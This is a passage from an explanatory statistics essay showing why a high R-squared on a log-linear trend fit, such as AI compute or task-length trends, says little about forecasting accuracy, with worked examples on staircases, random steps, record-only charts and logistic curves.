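# Why a high R-squared on a log-linear fit says little about predictive validity

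## Straight lines on a log axis, R-squared and predictive validity

A log-linear fit is a straight line through the logarithm of a quantity plotted against time. This is equivalent to fitting an exponential curve, in which the quantity grows by the same percentage every year. Engineers have long described technologies this way, most famously with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. People who follow artificial intelligence now draw similar lines for computing power, prices, and the length of task that AI systems can complete. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the trend in task length.

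Charts of this kind often include R-squared (R²), a number from zero to one that is higher when the points lie closer to the line relative to their overall spread. R² is different from predictive validity, which is how accurately the line forecasts values that nobody has observed yet. Readers often take a high R² as evidence of predictive validity. To judge how much evidence it provides, they need to know how it is calculated, starting with the logarithm.

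### Doubling on a log axis

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Quantity | Increase on the year before | Base-2 logarithm | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 1.51 |

When a quantity doubles every year, its yearly increase keeps growing, so on an ordinary axis the points curve upwards more and more steeply. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to the quantity, and it rises by exactly one a year. On a log axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between 1 and 2 is as tall as the gap between 16 and 32. Constant percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line, whatever the base of the logarithm. In base 10, the same points rise by 0.30 a year instead of 1.

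Exponential growth follows $y = a e^{bt}$, where $t$ is time, $a$ the starting value and $b$ the growth rate. Taking natural logarithms gives $\ln y = \ln a + bt$, a straight line with slope $b$. The doubling time $T$ is the time at which $e^{bT} = 2$, so $T = \ln 2 / b$, or about 0.693 divided by the slope. For a line in base-10 logarithms, the doubling time is about 0.301 divided by the slope, and in base 2 it is one divided by the slope. A line that climbs 0.2 a year in base 10 has a doubling time of 0.301/0.2, or about a year and a half.

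Distances from the line are also ratios. A point 0.30 above the line in base 10 is about twice the line's value, whether that value is 5 or 5 million. Scatter on a log axis is therefore naturally measured as a factor ("within a factor of 1.5") rather than an amount.

### Least squares and R², worked by hand

Real points do not fall exactly on a line, so we need a rule for choosing one, and the usual rule is least squares. A point's residual is its vertical distance from a candidate line, positive if the point is above the line and negative if it is below. The least-squares line is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

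R² compares that total with the total for a much cruder summary of the data, a flat line at the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the mean}}$$

R² is 0 if the sloping line fits the points no better than the flat one, and 1 if every point lies on the sloping line.

Suppose a quantity is 1, 2, 8, 8 and 16 in years 0 to 4. The base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2.2. The least-squares slope is the sum of (year minus mean year) times (logarithm minus mean logarithm), divided by the sum of squared (year minus mean year). Both sums are 10, so the slope is 1 and the doubling time is one year. A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, which is year 2 and a logarithm of 2.2, so its value at year 0 is 0.2.

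| Year | Quantity | Logarithm | Line | Residual | Residual squared | Distance from mean, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 4.84 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 2.2 | +0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.80 | 10.80 |

R² is 1 − 0.80/10.80, or 0.93. The residual scatter, or typical distance of the data from the line, is the square root of the average squared residual, which is √(0.80/5) = 0.4 doublings, or a factor of about 1.3.

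The table contains no data from year 5 or later. Extending the line to year 9 gives a forecast of 9.2 doublings, or 588. If the quantity keeps doubling every year from 16, it will reach 512, and the forecast will be 15% too high. If growth stops in year 4, the quantity will still be 16, and the forecast will be about 37 times the actual value. R² is 0.93 in both cases because it depends only on the five points and the line fitted to them.

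### The value depends on the scale

Converted back from logarithms, the fitted line becomes an exponential curve with values of about 1.1, 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. Compared with the actual values of 1, 2, 8, 8 and 16, this curve has an R² of 0.87 in original units, down from 0.93 on the log scale. Both figures are correct. They differ because residuals are ratios on the log scale but amounts in original units, so the two calculations give weight to different points.

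R² can be much lower in original units than on the log scale. University of Auckland's *R2 and Excel & Graphics Calculators* gives a teaching example with twelve points that rise from 15 to 685. Excel fits an exponential curve to them and prints R² = 0.8516, which is the value for the straight line through the logarithms. The same formula applied to the same points and curve in original units gives about 0.59. Most of the difference comes from the final point, where the curve is at about 1,112 and the data at 685. The curve is off by a factor of 1.6 there, less than the factor of 2.7 at the first point, but the error is 427 units, compared with 25 at the first point, and it makes up nearly three-quarters of the total squared error. The fit at the end of the series matters most for forecasting a thirteenth point, and the log scale makes the error there look modest.

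The Auckland statisticians call Excel's figure wrong and tell students not to use it. Their objection is fair as far as the label goes, because a reader who sees R² next to a curve in original units will assume it describes that curve. But the log-scale R² correctly describes the line through the logarithms, and it is usually the more sensible figure for a series that spans several powers of ten, because in original units the last few points largely determine R². Whoever makes a chart should state which scale the R² refers to.

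Kvålseth (1983), in *Note on the R2 measure of goodness of fit for nonlinear models*, warned that researchers in the behavioural sciences often miscalculated and misread R² for exponential and power curves. Two years later he listed eight formulas for R² in use and proposed a ninth. Six of the nine agree for an ordinary straight line with an intercept, but even those six can differ widely for other fits. *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, the guide to the kvr2 software package, which computes all nine, gives an example of a line forced through the origin and fitted to ten points, where the nine values range from about −20 to 26. Scott and Wild (1991), in *Transformations and R^2*, described a real case in which two models were the same for all practical purposes but had very different values of R² on their transformed scales.

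Comparing an R² of 0.98 on logarithms with an R² of 0.95 in original units does not show which model is better. Both must first be put on the same scale. *General Prediction Theory and the Role of R2* (Christensen, 2007) does this with Hooker's measurements of air pressure and the boiling point of water. A quadratic curve fitted to the pressures has an R² of 0.9984, while a straight line fitted to the logarithms of pressure has an R² of 0.9980 on the log scale. When the second model's predictions are converted back to pressure, its R² is 0.9983, and the two models predict almost equally well.

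### What predictive validity means

A trend's predictive validity is its accuracy for a particular quantity, at a particular distance ahead, by a particular measure of error. A complete claim includes all three, as in "forecasts of this price five years ahead miss by a factor of 1.4 at the median". A claim that leaves any of them out is hard to check.

Errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) reprints results for an economic model that the econometrician Henri Theil tested on two industries, and the model's accuracy depended on both the industry and the horizon. For basic metals, the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) rose from 10.4 one year ahead to 48.2 eight years ahead. For agriculture, forestry and fishing, it rose from 4.0 to 11.0.

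The choice of error measure can change which forecast looks better. Armstrong retells the case of J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant whose 1884 tornado forecasts were correct 917 times out of 934, or 98.2%. A forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.5%. But Finley predicted 11 of the 14 tornadoes, and the constant forecast would have missed them all. The percentage correct was a poor measure for people who wanted to know when to take shelter.

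The direct way to measure a trend line's predictive validity is to compare its forecasts with data not used to make them. This can be done by waiting for new data or by a hindcast, which is a forecast made from data up to some past date. Armstrong classifies fit to the calibration data and forecasting tests as separate kinds of evidence. In his checklist of principles, he says not to use R-square and not to choose a time-series model by its fit within the sample.

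### Fit inside the sample

Least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals on the data being fitted, so the line has an advantage on those points that it will not have on later ones. In the extreme case of two observations, the line passes through both points exactly and R² is 1, but this does not show whether a third point will fall on the line.

With more points the advantage shrinks, but another problem remains: data with very different shapes can have the same R². The statistician Francis Anscombe showed this in 1973 with four invented datasets, arguing against the belief, quoted in Scientific American, that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". Rodríguez, in *The Anscombe Datasets*, lists what the four have in common. Each has eleven observations, the same means, the same fitted line y = 3 + 0.5x, and the same R² of 0.67. Their plots look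 completely different. The first is an ordinary scatter around a line. The second is a smooth arch that peaks at x = 11 and is falling by x = 14, where the data end, while the fitted line is still rising. In the third, ten points lie almost perfectly on a different line, and a single outlier pulls the fitted line away from them. In the fourth, ten points share one value of x, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. A forecaster would have a reasonable basis for extending the common line to x = 20 in the first dataset, but none in the second.

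An R² of 0.67 is unimpressive for a trend line, and even wrong models can score higher. In *Lecture 10*, Shalizi (2015) simulated 200 points from the curve y = (x − 1)², multiplying each by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The curve falls until x = 1 and then rises ever faster, so a straight line is plainly the wrong shape, yet its R² was 0.745. A rerun in the May 2024 version of the notes, on Carnegie Mellon University's website, gave 0.791. A wrong model's R² can be arbitrarily close to one. In Christensen's real boiling-point data, a straight line through the untransformed pressures has an R² of 0.992, but a plot of its residuals still shows what he calls "a palpable lack of fit".

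A model with a low R² can also predict well. Shalizi points out that R² can be arbitrarily low even when the model is exactly right, if the noise is large or the data cover a short range. Suppose a quantity truly grows by 2% a year, and someone measures it monthly for five years with a typical error of 5%. The right model is a straight line on a log axis, but its R² will be only about 0.25. If the growth continues, a forecast from that line for a year ahead will typically miss the measured value by about 5%, an accuracy that most planners would welcome but few would guess from the R².

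R² stays exactly the same if one swaps the axes and predicts the year from the quantity, even though nobody thinks that a rising transistor count explains the date. Shalizi cites this symmetry as an objection to calling R² the share of variance that the model "explains", as textbooks often do.

### The slope's p-value and the choice of index

Regression software usually prints a p-value next to R². It is the probability of getting a slope at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true slope were zero and every other assumption of the model held. A tiny p-value is good evidence against a flat line, but it is not evidence that the relationship is straight, because straightness is one of the model's assumptions. In Shalizi's simulation, where the straight line is visibly wrong, the p-values clustered around 10⁻⁶⁰, and the largest in ten thousand runs was around 10⁻³⁵. The slopes for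 Anscombe's datasets are also significant, with p-values of about 0.002 in regression output from Duke University, including the slope that depends on a single point. A p-value can help establish whether computing power has grown at all over the past decade, but it is of little use for judging whether that growth will continue at the same rate.

A line can closely fit the index on the vertical axis, and even forecast it well, when the index has little to do with what people care about. An index has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Armstrong tests this by estimating the same quantity in different ways. For a model of photographic sales abroad, he gathered four estimates of how strongly demand responds to income, which ranged from 0.9 to 1.6, and took their rough agreement as support. The equivalent test for a technology trend would be to compare the index with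 others meant to track the same thing. Suppose an analyst plots AI systems' scores on a programming test, gets a close fit, and correctly forecasts next year's score. No statistic computed from the scores alone can show whether software companies will get more work done.

### A dispute about R² and prediction

Shalizi thinks R² is close to worthless and says he has "never found a situation where it helped at all". Christensen agrees that it does not measure goodness of fit but defends it as a fundamental measure of a model's predictive ability, which seems to directly contradict Armstrong's advice.

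Much of the disagreement disappears once Christensen's meaning of prediction is clear. He treats the x values as a random sample from a population and considers how well a model predicts y for other members of it. For the boiling-point data, a new case would be another reading at a temperature like those already in the table. He adds that the nature of the population deserves careful thought, and that comparing R² between very different collections of x values is inappropriate. He also describes R² as an "internal measure", one that uses the same data for fitting and scoring. In a trend over time, x is the date, so every future date lies outside the sample. Christensen's argument therefore supports using the line to fill in a missing year in the middle of a series, but not to extend the series past its end.

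Reference works have sometimes conflated goodness of fit with predictive accuracy. An archived Wikipedia article, *Coefficient of determination*, presents R² as a guide to how well a model will predict "future outcomes". An investment dictionary on the reference site Slovaronline goes further and treats a perfect score as a sign of "a very reliable model for future forecasts". By this reasoning, a straight line on a log axis with an R² close to one fits the data closely and will therefore forecast well.

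## Why almost any series that grows by orders of magnitude scores near one

A high R² is weak evidence of predictive validity for a quantity that has grown a thousandfold, because it is usually easy to get. R² compares the sloping line with a flat line at the average. For such a series, the flat line runs far above the early points and far below the late ones, so most upward-sloping lines fit much better.

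The size of the margin depends on whether the quantity grew steadily with noise around the trend, in sudden jumps, in random steps, or along a smooth, non-exponential curve. The results below assume evenly spaced dates and an R² computed on the log scale.

### Range against scatter

Suppose a quantity grows exponentially and its readings scatter around the fitted line. Let G be the line's rise over the window and σ the residual scatter, both in log10 units. Growth by a factor of 10,000 gives G = 4, and scatter of a factor of two gives σ = 0.30.

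Least squares splits the total spread of the points exactly into the spread of the line's own values and the spread of the residuals. R² is the line's share of the total. At evenly spaced dates, the line's values climb in equal steps from the bottom of the range to the top, and their average squared distance from the midpoint is about G²/12 (the average of x² between −G/2 and G/2). The average squared residual is σ². So

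$$R^2 \approx \frac{G^2/12}{G^2/12 + \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 12\sigma^2/G^2}$$

The formula is approximate only because G²/12 assumes many dates. For n dates, multiplying G²/12 by (n+1)/(n−1) makes the formula exact. In the earlier five-point example, the line rose by 4 doublings with a scatter of 0.4 doublings, so the corrected formula gives 1/1.08, or 0.93, which matches the result worked out by hand. Doublings work as well as factors of ten because only the ratio of σ to G matters.

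| Growth over the window | R², many dates | R², twelve dates | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.48 | 0.52 | factor of 2 |
| 100-fold | 0.79 | 0.81 | factor of 2 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.94 | 0.95 | factor of 2 |
| 100-million-fold | 0.98 | 0.99 | factor of 2 |

The points are no closer to the fitted line in the bottom row than in the top row. R² rises only because the flat line fits the points worse.

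One way to raise R² is therefore to include older data. Suppose a quantity grows tenfold every five years and typically scatters around the trend by a factor of two. Ten years of data give an R² of about 0.79, and forty years give 0.98. The longer series gives a more precise estimate of the slope if growth was equally fast throughout the forty years, but next year's reading will still typically miss the line by a factor of two.

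The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who knows R² and the range can recover the scatter:

$$\sigma \approx G\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{12R^2}}$$

An R² of 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of about 10% if the quantity grew tenfold, a factor of 1.5 if it grew ten-thousandfold, and a factor of 2.1 if it grew a hundred-million-fold.

*Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (Shalizi, 2012) gives the general formula R² = b²v/(b²v + s), where b is the slope, v is the variance of x and s is the variance of the noise. In a trend over time, x is the date, so the length of the window determines v.

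### Jumps and staircases

Even if its growth isn't exponential, a series of n evenly spaced points that never falls and ends higher than it began has an R² of at least 3/(n+1). This lower bound is exact.

First, consider a series that is flat except for one jump, with k points before the jump and n−k after it. Working through the least-squares sums gives

$$R^2 = \frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}$$

Second, R-squared is smallest when the jump comes right after the first point or right before the last. Putting k = 1 or k = n−1 into the formula gives 3/(n+1).

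Third, every monotone series is a sum of such jumps. The correlation between a series and the date, which here is the square root of R², is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. When jumps are added, their covariances with the date add up, but the standard deviation of the sum is at most the sum of their standard deviations. The sum's correlation with the date is therefore at least as high as the lowest correlation for any single jump.

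For twelve points the bound is 3/13, or 0.23. If the logarithms are eleven zeros followed by a one, the squared distances from the mean sum to 0.917 and the squared residuals sum to 0.705, so R² is 0.23. The height of the jump makes no difference, because multiplying every logarithm by the same number leaves R² unchanged. A quantity that stays flat for eleven readings and then grows a millionfold before the twelfth also has an R² of 0.23, with a typical distance from the line of a factor of 28. With a hundred points the bound drops to 0.03.

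So growth by orders of magnitude does not guarantee a high R². The growth also has to be spread over the window, though not very evenly. With twelve points, R² is 0.23 when the single jump comes at the last reading. Moving the jump earlier, one reading at a time, raises R² to 0.42, 0.57, 0.67, 0.73 and finally 0.76, when the jump is halfway through. With many points, one jump halfway through an otherwise flat series gives 0.75.

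More jumps bring R² close to one. Consider a staircase of m levels, all equally long and equally high. Its R² is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}$$

If we measure time in units of the time spent at one level, each date is the midpoint of its level plus an offset. The offsets have a variance of 1/12, and the dates across all m levels have a variance of m²/12, so the level accounts for all but 1/m² of the variance of the date. R² is the same with the axes swapped, so the date also accounts for 1 − 1/m² of the variance of the level. That is 0.75 for two levels, 0.89 for three, 0.96 for five and 0.99 for ten. The formula is exact for continuous observation and almost exact for regular readings.

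Suppose a company replaces its computing cluster every January with one ten times as large and makes no other changes. A log-linear fit to twenty quarterly readings over five years has an R² of 0.96. The fitted line rises by a factor of about nine a year, which is a fair summary of the whole period. But someone who used the line to estimate growth from March to September would expect the cluster to triple, when it does not grow at all.

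### Random numbers in order

Real series are rarely as tidy as a staircase. A less tidy monotone series can be made by drawing a large set of random numbers and sorting them from smallest to largest. A line can then be fitted to the sorted values against their positions in the list. The numbers have no history or growth rate, and they rise only because they were sorted.

The R² of such a line is the square of the correlation between the random values and their ranks. Zhang (2021) worked out this correlation for several distributions in *Further Examples Related to Correlations Between Variables and Ranks*. The table gives the resulting R² in the limit of a large sample.

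| Distribution of the numbers | Correlation with rank | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 0.977 | 0.95 |
| Laplace (more extreme values than the normal) | 0.919 | 0.84 |
| Exponential | 0.866 | 0.75 |
| Weibull with shape 0.5 (very skewed) | 0.581 | 0.34 |

If the logarithms of a quantity follow a bell curve, sorting alone gives an R² of 0.95. R² is lower for skewed distributions because most of the numbers bunch at the bottom and a few lie far above them, so nearly all the rise comes at the end of the sorted list. Zhang shows that the correlation can fall towards zero as the skew increases, much as it does for a long series with a single late jump.

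When statisticians measure fit on sorted data, they don't use zero as the baseline. The Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check of whether a sample came from a normal distribution, uses a statistic W that resembles a squared correlation and has a positive minimum. *Shapiro Wilk*, a page in the online reference StatsRef, warns that small samples often produce high values of W even when they are not normal. Testers therefore compare W with tables or simulations for the same sample size. The equivalent for a growth trend would be to compare its R² with what random growth produces.

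### Random steps

A quantity starts at 1. Each year it grows tenfold if a coin lands heads and stays the same if it lands tails, so eleven tosses give twelve yearly values. If the tosses are heads, heads, tails, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, the base-10 logarithms of those values are 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The sum of squared distances from the mean is 34.92 and the sum of squared residuals from a straight-line fit is 2.10, so R² is 0.94, despite three years in a row without growth. If all five tails had come first, R² would still have been 0.84.

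This result is typical. Let c be the standard deviation of the steps divided by their mean, so that c = 0 means perfectly even growth. For the coin, both are half a factor of ten, so c = 1. If the steps are independent of one another, then

$$1 - R^2 \approx \frac{0.8\,c^2}{n}$$

The derivation uses the spread of accumulated random steps around a fitted line. *Consistency of detrended fluctuation analysis* (Løvsletten, 2016) studies a method that cuts a series into windows, fits a curve in each and measures the remaining variation. Its formula for straight-line fits implies that, for n accumulated steps with standard deviation s, the expected average squared residual is exactly s²(n²−4)/(15n), or about s²n/15. If the mean step is μ, the line rises by about μn, and its values have a variance of about μ²n²/12. Dividing the residual by this variance gives (12/15)c²/n, or 0.8c²/n, where c = s/μ.

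For c = 1, R² averages about 0.93 with twelve points and 0.99 with a hundred, though individual runs vary. Including the random steps in the total spread raises the twelve-point figure to 0.94. The formula is accurate when c²/n is small and fails when a few rare jumps account for most of the growth.

The fit improves with more points because total growth is proportional to the number of steps, while the random deviations grow only with the square root of that number. Each value also starts from the one before, so a year of unusually high growth raises all the later values, and neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign. This serial correlation makes the series look like a trend with gentle waves around it, even though each year's growth was random and independent of the others.

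A random series with no average growth can still produce a moderate R². Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, examined random walks whose steps average zero. A line fitted to such a series against time has an R² of around 0.44, however long the series is. They also found that conventional tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one, so even a highly significant slope in such a series may be due to chance.

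The size of the steps does not appear in the formula. If heads meant 1% growth instead of tenfold growth, R² would be the same, provided that the readings were perfectly accurate. Growth by orders of magnitude matters because real readings are not. When a series has both random steps and independent scatter σ around its level, the two contributions roughly add:

$$1 - R^2 \approx \frac{12\sigma^2}{G^2} + \frac{0.8\,c^2}{n}$$

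If a quantity grows a hundred-thousandfold over twenty readings, with scatter of a factor of 1.5 and steps as irregular as the coin's, the scatter lowers R² by 0.015 and the uneven steps lower it by 0.04, leaving about 0.95. Many technology series cover such a large range, and include so many separate advances, that neither the scatter nor the unevenness of the advances has much effect on R².

### Smooth curves that are not exponentials

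A series can also have no noise and still not be exponential. Let t run from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at the end, and let the logarithm of the quantity be proportional to t^p. If p = 1, growth is exponential. The growth rate falls over the window if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1.

For a straight-line fit, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. The variance of t is 1/12. The variance of t^p is p²/((2p+1)(p+1)²), and the covariance of the two is p/(2(p+1)(p+2)). Most of the terms cancel, leaving

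$$R^2 = \frac{3(2p+1)}{(p+2)^2}$$

This is exact for continuous observation. Twelve evenly spaced readings give slightly different values, such as 0.93 instead of 0.94 for p = 2. The table also compares the line with the curve at the end of the window, for a quantity that grows a millionfold.

| p | R² | True growth rate at the end, relative to the line's | Line's value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
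| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.6 times | 2.5 times too high |
| 1 | 1 | the same | correct |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.5 times | too low by a factor of 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2 times | too low by a factor of 10 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 3.3 times | too low by a factor of 63 |

For p = 2, the growth rate starts at zero and climbs steadily, so no single growth rate describes the period. The straight line still accounts for fifteen-sixteenths of the variance. This is because t² is the sum of a straight line, t − 1/6, with a variance of 1/12, and the remaining curvature, t² − t + 1/6, with a variance of 1/180, a ratio of fifteen to one. The curvature raises both ends of the curve and lowers the middle, but only by a little compared with the rise from one end to the other.

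The R² values in this table do not depend on how much the quantity grows, but the fitted line's error does. With p = 2, R² is 0.94 for both thousandfold and billionfold growth. The line ends a factor of 3.2 too low in the first case and a factor of 32 too low in the second.

*Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design*, a list of maxims from the University of Maryland's Space Systems Laboratory, includes an engineering joke about this, Mar's Law: "Everything is linear if plotted log-log with a fat magic marker."

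Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, notes that R² is often high for large datasets even when the relationship is visibly curved, provided that y varies substantially with x. His example plots city size against national rank, with logarithms on both axes. The straight-line fits for Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom all have an R² above 0.99. For Brazil, the fit to the ranked cities has a slope of 0.908, with a standard error of only 0.001. Maximum likelihood, a method that picks the slope under which the observed data are most probable, gives values from 1.00 to 1.19, depending on how one sets up the problem.

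A slope of 0.908 implies that the largest city has about 65 times as many people as the hundredth, while 1.19 implies 240 times. Altmann also found that changing the minimum city size moved the estimates by about 0.2, far more than the standard errors suggested. He recommends checking the residuals for a pattern, which would reveal curvature that R² does not detect.

### Charts that plot only records

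Charts of technological progress often include only systems that set a record. A chart of the best AI system to date, for example, includes a new system only if it beats all the earlier ones. Each point must therefore be higher than the last, however the omitted systems performed.

Here is an invented series of twelve systems, one a year, with the base-10 logarithm of each system's score. The records are in bold.

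| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | **0** | **1.0** | 0.2 | **1.4** | 0.6 | **2.0** | 0.9 | 1.1 | **2.6** | 1.5 | **3.1** | 1.9 |

A line through all twelve systems has an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.95 for a line through the six records. Fitting only the records also shortens the estimated doubling time from about 1.6 years to 1.1.

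The line through the records suits a reader interested in the best available system, and the line through all twelve suits one interested in a typical new system. Their R² values are not comparable, because dropping the weaker systems removed most of the scatter. For records, an R² of 0.5 or 0.6 would be remarkably low. The exact bound of 3/(n+1) applies only to evenly spaced dates, which records seldom have, but R² is above zero for any rising series.

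Altmann describes the same problem in two other common charts. Cumulative plots, such as the number of people with at least a given income, and ranked plots, such as cities in order of size, can only move in one direction. He calls this pattern "a feature of the representation", not a sign of regularity in the data. Any smooth curve also looks straight over a short enough stretch, so researchers have a rule of thumb that a power law should hold over more than two orders of magnitude before they accept it. This reduces the risk of mistaking a short stretch of a curve for a power law, but a longer range also raises R².

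Records can rise even when new systems are no better on average than old ones. Suppose each new system's log score is a random draw from the same exponential distribution. In an exponential distribution, the amount by which a draw exceeds a threshold does not depend on the threshold. Each record therefore beats the last by an independent random amount with c = 1, which is as irregular as the coin tosses. Twelve such records plotted in order would have an R² of about 0.93.

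Getting twelve records would take many systems, though. The expected number of records among N draws from one distribution is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 3 for twelve systems, 7.5 for a thousand, and 12 for around 90,000. The records would also come further and further apart, so the chart would flatten out when plotted against calendar time. A long run of records from a modest number of systems is therefore good evidence that the technology has improved, but a high R² adds little evidence that it improved at a steady rate.

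### Growing series with a low R²

Some growing series do have a low R², most often because their scatter is large compared with their total growth, as in the earlier example of 2% annual growth. If a quantity triples over the window and individual readings vary by a factor of two, R² is about 0.17. This happens on charts that cover a few years and mix very different products, such as cheap and expensive computers.

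Daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000 are an extreme case because they show hardly any long-term growth. Shalizi fitted a smooth curve to them. The curve could bend to follow the seasons, which a straight line cannot, but its R² was still only about 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the definition. Its typical error was about 12 deaths a day, a figure that someone planning hospital capacity could use directly.

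Growth that comes very late also lowers R², even when it is smooth. If the logarithm is proportional to t¹⁰, the quantity barely changes in the first half of the window and then grows rapidly, and R² is 0.44 however large the total growth. An epidemic would look like this on a chart that starts years before the first outbreak.

The last reason is a reversal. If a quantity grows a thousandfold and then shrinks back at the same rate, the best straight line through its logarithms is flat and R² is zero. A shorter reversal lowers R² much less. If the quantity grows for three-quarters of the window and shrinks at the same rate for the final quarter, R² is still about 0.82, and the fitted line slopes upward even though the quantity is falling by the end.

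## Why the fit cannot choose between exponential, logistic and piecewise curves

Many curves can fit the same data with a high R², so a value near one does not show which of them the data follow. An exponential keeps growing at the same percentage rate, a logistic curve levels off at a ceiling, and a piecewise trend switches from one growth rate to another. All three can be nearly identical over the years with data and still give forecasts that differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

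### The gap between a logistic and its early exponential

In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate starts near some value r and falls as the quantity y approaches its ceiling K:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

The solution, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl-Verhulst logistic process* derives, is

$$y = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which y reaches half its ceiling. Long before t₀ the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the curve almost coincides with the pure exponential E = Ke^{r(t − t₀)}. A little algebra gives the exact relation between the two, y = E(1 − y/K). On a natural-log scale, the exponential is therefore above the logistic by

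$$\ln E - \ln y = -\ln\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by logistic | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 100-fold |
| 5% | 1.05 | 20-fold |
| 10% | 1.11 | 10-fold |
| 30% | 1.43 | 3.3-fold |
| 50% | 2 | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1-fold |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve and its early exponential differ by 11%, which few technology series are precise enough to show. If readings typically scatter by a factor of 1.4, the gap is as large as the scatter only when 1 − y/K = 1/1.4, or y = 0.29K, and by then the quantity has fewer than two doublings left. Several readings together could reveal a smaller gap, but the analyst does not have the true early exponential to compare them with. The fitted line also uses the late readings, which make its slope shallower and hide part of the gap.

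In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule wrote that early logistic growth "can hardly be distinguished from growth in geometric progression", in a passage reprinted in Shulman's *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (1997). He also noted that a population whose percentage growth keeps rising cannot be following a simple logistic, because a logistic's percentage growth rate falls from the very start.

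Fitting a logistic from the outset does not avoid the problem, because early data determine only the growth rate r and the product Ke^{−rt₀}, where K is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point. A ceiling ten times higher, with an inflection point later by (ln 10)/r, gives practically the same early curve. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) simulated data from a logistic with a ceiling of 1, r = 1 and t₀ = 0. He drew 16 random dates, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and estimated the ceiling with a standard curve-fitting routine. The routine failed to find an answer with dates between −5 and −2, and failed again with dates up to the inflection point. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 when the dates ran to t = 2, and from 0.90 to 1.18 when they ran to t = 3, where the curve is at 95% of its ceiling.

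Cook's noise was larger than the curve until about t = −3, which made his first task unusually hard, but more data would not have solved the problem. A commenter on Cook's post repeated the exercise with 10,000 observations from the left tail, using a Bayesian method that always returns an answer. The growth rate came out between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling and the inflection date remained poorly determined because a change in one could offset a change in the other.

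### A logistic with an R² of 0.998

The same logistic, with a ceiling of 1, r = 1 and t₀ = 0, grows about 11,000-fold between t = −10 and t = 0, from 0.000045 to 0.5. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of its noise-free values at t = −10, −9, …, 0 has an R² of 0.998 and a typical error of 15%. But the quantity can at most double after t = 0. At t = 10 it is just below 1, while the extended line reaches about 9,700.

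| Last reading | Share of ceiling | R² | Line's value at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = −3 | 5% | 0.99998 | 20,000 times too high |
| t = 0 | 50% | 0.998 | 9,700 times too high |
| t = 2 | 88% | 0.984 | 2,600 times too high |

R² falls very slowly as the curve bends. At t = 2, the quantity can grow only another 14% and the line is already 2.7 times too high, yet R² is still 0.984, which most readers would take as confirmation of the exponential. R² stays high because eleven of the thirteen readings come from the first half of the climb to the ceiling, and these dominate the calculation.

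These readings have no noise. If they also scattered by a factor of 1.4, the bend in the series that ends at half the ceiling would raise the typical distance from the line only from a factor of 1.40 to 1.44. An analyst could test for curvature by adding a squared term to the line. The estimated curvature would typically be about 1.2 times its standard error, but with eleven readings it needs to be about 2.3 times to pass the usual 5% test. In most such datasets the test would therefore miss the bend, even though the series can double only once more before reaching the ceiling.

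A log scale can hide the bend in a growth curve. *Reproductive Potential and Population Growth of the Worm Enchytraeus buchholzi* reports exponential and logistic fits to the same laboratory counts, and the two curves lie close together for the first seven days. On the log scale, the exponential passed a goodness-of-fit test with a probability above 0.997. That probability fell to almost zero when the curve was converted back to numbers of worms, so the paper rejects the exponential. The logistic still had a probability of 0.48 after conversion.

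### Growth rates that change partway

Growth can also change speed without approaching a ceiling. Suppose the logarithm of a quantity rises at rate a in the first half of the window and at rate b in the second half. If we measure time from the middle of the window, the logarithm is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\,t + \frac{b-a}{2}\,|t|$$

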